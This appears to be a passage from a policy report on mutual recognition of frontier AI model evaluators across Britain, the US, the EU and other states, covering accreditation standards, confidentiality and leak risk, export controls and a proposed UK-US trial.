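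As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, issued in 2025, requires that evaluators have at least open-ended access to query the model, adequate computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the evaluation. None of the eight evaluations in their sample that involved an African evaluator documented all these conditions for the African participants, and they think few academic evaluations anywhere would.

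AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, so a firm could meet it with one developer and not with the next. That makes it a poor basis for a five-year accreditation, but a recognition agreement could require evaluators to state in every report whether the evaluation met the standard.

ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, suits model evaluators better than the ISO/IEC standards on AI management, because an accreditor can apply it to a particular test. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify organisations against it, but a certifier can be good at auditing a company's procedures without knowing how to get a model to write malicious software. ISO is also developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which may eventually give accreditors more methods to check.

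| Standard or law | Competence | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's 2026 guidance | Yes, for automated tests | No | No duty, though it suggests keeping test questions private |
| AEF-1 | Only indirectly, through time and resources | Yes | None in Adan and colleagues' summary |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Yes, for each listed test | Yes | Yes, through legally enforceable commitments |
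| ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes, for auditing management systems | Yes | Yes, through the general standard for certifiers |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | The evaluator must agree to protect secrets |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for compliance audits | Yes, mainly financial | The developer may impose it |
| California SB 813 | Yes, under criteria the state has yet to write | Yes | No explicit duty, but security lapses can count towards suspension |

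None of these creates a crime of leaking test results, and suspending a firm doesn't stop the employee who leaked from finding another job.

### Six conditions for recognition

Mutual recognition would require an agreed test method. The Network's members agree on principles, such as documenting methods well enough for others to repeat a test and reporting uncertainty. But UK AISI lists as open questions how to test whole AI systems, what information to share and how flexible report templates should be. The members could probably recognise each other's automated question-and-answer tests now, but only if they also checked the automated judges, which made many mistakes in the Network's 2025 exercises. They don't yet have a comparable method for agents or red-teaming.

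Mutual recognition requires evaluators to have **a comparable status in each state**, and this condition is not met. A Californian designation will mainly concern audits of a company's internal controls, a British laboratory accreditation would concern a particular test, and the EU's notified bodies deal with high-risk systems. A state that treated these as equivalent might accept an evaluator for work that nobody had checked it could do.

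**Equivalent secrecy and penalties.** Neither Britain nor the United States ordinarily makes it a crime for a private tester to leak a developer's results to a newspaper. Their laws are equivalent on this point but too weak to reassure the developer, so an agreement needs to require a minimum level of protection as well as equivalence. For government staff, the gap between British criminal law and the EU's disciplinary rules could be a bigger obstacle, depending on the information.

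Most of what peer checks need exists. Accreditors already review each other, and institutes have compared their scores in joint exercises. But an assessor who watches a test of an unreleased model becomes one more person who can leak the results. The assessor could watch a test of a public model instead, which would show whether the evaluator runs tests competently but reveal much less about whether it protects secrets.

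**A route to suspension.** California's agency must set up procedures that consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, and British accreditors can already suspend a laboratory. But neither has a duty to tell other countries, so a firm suspended by a British accreditor on Monday could still be testing a model in California on Tuesday. An agreement should require notice of a suspension within a day, since testing often lasts only days or weeks, and should let any state stop relying on the firm immediately.

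**Government consent to foreign access.** The American export ban and the request to withhold models from British testers in 2026 showed that a foreign evaluator may need more than the developer's permission to test a model. An agreement could require the US government to decide within, say, ten days whether an approved evaluator may proceed. The United States would almost certainly keep a right to refuse on national security grounds. The Common Criteria survived with a similar exception for products that protect classified information, but that exception concerned how a government used a product, whereas a US refusal could prevent the evaluation itself.

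### From London to California and Brussels

Suppose a private testing firm in London obtains British accreditation for an automated hacking test. It wants to test a Californian developer's unreleased model and have the AI Office accept its report. Some of these steps are already possible, some depend on permission, and some have no legal basis.

| Step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A British accreditor approves the firm's hacking test | Possible under ISO/IEC 17025, though no scheme for frontier models is publicly known |
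| The developer gives the firm access | Passes if the developer agrees, because accreditation gives no right to it |
| The US government allows the test | Passes if the government raises no objection, but it can stop here |
| The firm keeps the results secret | Depends mainly on its contract and its own security |
| The report counts in an Illinois audit | Passes as evidence, but doesn't replace the audit |
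| The developer gives the report to the AI Office | Passes |
| The AI Office must accept the findings | Stops here |

The American steps depend on where the firm works and what it can access. If its staff use the model through an interface from London, the developer can keep the weights in California, but an export control could still cover access to the model. If they travel to the developer's office, letting British staff use the model there could count as a deemed export. Accreditation wouldn't exempt them from either rule. Illinois law doesn't treat giving a model to an evaluator as deploying it, so the developer can arrange the test without publishing the transparency report that accompanies a new model's release.

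The report has a good chance of being useful in Brussels even without recognition. The developer could name the firm as one of the independent evaluators that the code of practice calls for and include the report in its submission. The firm would have to show that its tests were internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, as the code requires according to the Network's guidance. But the AI Office could still ask for more evidence or repeat the test. Britain and the EU have no agreement that makes a British laboratory's findings on a general-purpose model binding in Brussels, and extending Article 39 to Britain wouldn't create one.

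If one of the firm's employees gave the scores to a reporter, the consequences would be much like those of the London leak, except that the Official Secrets Act wouldn't cover a tester working only for a developer. Accreditation wouldn't give American prosecutors or the AI Office any new power over the employee.

### Fewer tests and fewer people with access

Recognition would let developers avoid repeating the same test for several governments. It could also improve secrecy. If five countries each assign ten people to test a version of a model with its safeguards removed, 50 people can use that version. If one country runs the test and the other four read a short report, only ten can. The readers could still leak the scores, as the London employee did, but they couldn't use the model to plan a cyberattack.

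Mutual recognition would also make better use of scarce testers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. It recommends that countries coordinate their tests to produce evidence that others can compare and review. Many of these countries would presumably start by accepting others' results rather than producing their own.

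Smaller states might gain less influence than this suggests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing hardware, so it might struggle to qualify as a recognised tester. If Kenya simply accepted British results, it could learn about a model sooner but couldn't insist on more tests of fraud in Kiswahili. An agreement that gave each member some computing time and a share in choosing the tests would help smaller states more than recognition alone.

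Repeating a test can expose errors. The 2024 pilot uncovered some because three institutes had run the same questions, and a single recognised test would have hidden them. Recognition also works badly when methods change faster than accreditors review them. An accreditor may renew a laboratory's approval only every five years, while a test can become too easy for the strongest models within months. The laboratory could then still be competent to run a test that is no longer informative. An agreement should therefore set an expiry date for each approved test as well as for the accreditation.

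### How much one weak member matters

A developer that shares unreleased results with a group of countries takes on the combined risk of a leak from any of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

Each p is one member's chance of leaking in a given year. In an invented example where nine members each have a 1% chance, the combined chance is about 8.6%. Adding a tenth member with a 10% chance raises it to about 17.8%, so a single member with poor security doubles the risk. The calculation assumes every member receives the same secrets. If the tenth receives results only after the model's release, it adds almost nothing to the risk of an early leak.

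National security makes the problem harder. A British evaluator may protect secrets perfectly and still learn something that the US government doesn't want any foreigner to know, such as how to disable safeguards that an American company hasn't yet fixed. Better British laws can't remove that objection. The United States can reasonably delay access to such a method long enough for the company to fix its safeguards, but it has much less reason to withhold an ordinary benchmark score.

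### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify states rather than individual companies. Each state would regulate the AI companies in its territory, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules and enforcement met shared standards. To give states a reason to join, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also restrict exports of AI chips to those jurisdictions. The plan borrows from civil aviation and shipping, where international bodies set standards and audit states' compliance.

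The proposal concerns AI regulation in general, but the Network could adapt it to evaluators. An international body would examine Britain's accreditors, secrecy laws and record of enforcement. Once Britain passed, the other members would accept any evaluator it had properly approved. If the Network's ten members instead assessed one another in pairs, they would need up to 45 bilateral agreements.

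Certifying countries would suit the problem of secrecy quite well, because protecting a developer's secrets depends on a country's police and courts as well as on the testing firm. But a certified country can still have bad evaluators, so members would need the right to reject an evaluator without rejecting its country. The certificate should also rate competence and secrecy separately, as American law does for medicine regulators.

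Trade penalties would be much harder to adapt. Banning imports makes sense when a country tolerates dangerous AI, but it would be far too harsh a response to a tester who leaked a score. The other members would also find it difficult to ban imports from the United States, since they want American models. The US government has little reason to let an international organisation decide which foreigners may see those models, and a certification scheme without the United States would not cover most unreleased frontier models.

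### Recognising methods and results

The Network could begin by recognising methods. Its members would agree that a test counts as valid if the evaluator follows a published protocol and provides logs to prove it. They wouldn't have to exchange any secrets, and the July 2026 guidance already supplies much of the protocol for automated tests. But this would save little work, because each country would still have to run the test or find someone else's result.

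Recognising results for released models would save more, with little risk to secrecy. If Singapore tested a public model in Malay, Canada could use the score and spend its time on French. Canada would need the logs, the exact version of the model and the right to repeat some of the questions. The results would arrive too late to influence the release, but could still help a government decide whether to use the model or warn the public about it.

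For unreleased models, a small trial between the UK and US institutes is more realistic than an agreement among all ten members. The developer's contracts would have to let both institutes see the results, and the US government would have to consent. Each institute could run half of an automated test and then repeat a random tenth of the other's questions. If the repeated results matched the originals within a margin set beforehand, each institute would accept the rest of the other's results. If they didn't, the institutes would investigate. Each institute would run 55% of the questions instead of all of them, and either could still repeat the whole test if it doubted the other's work.
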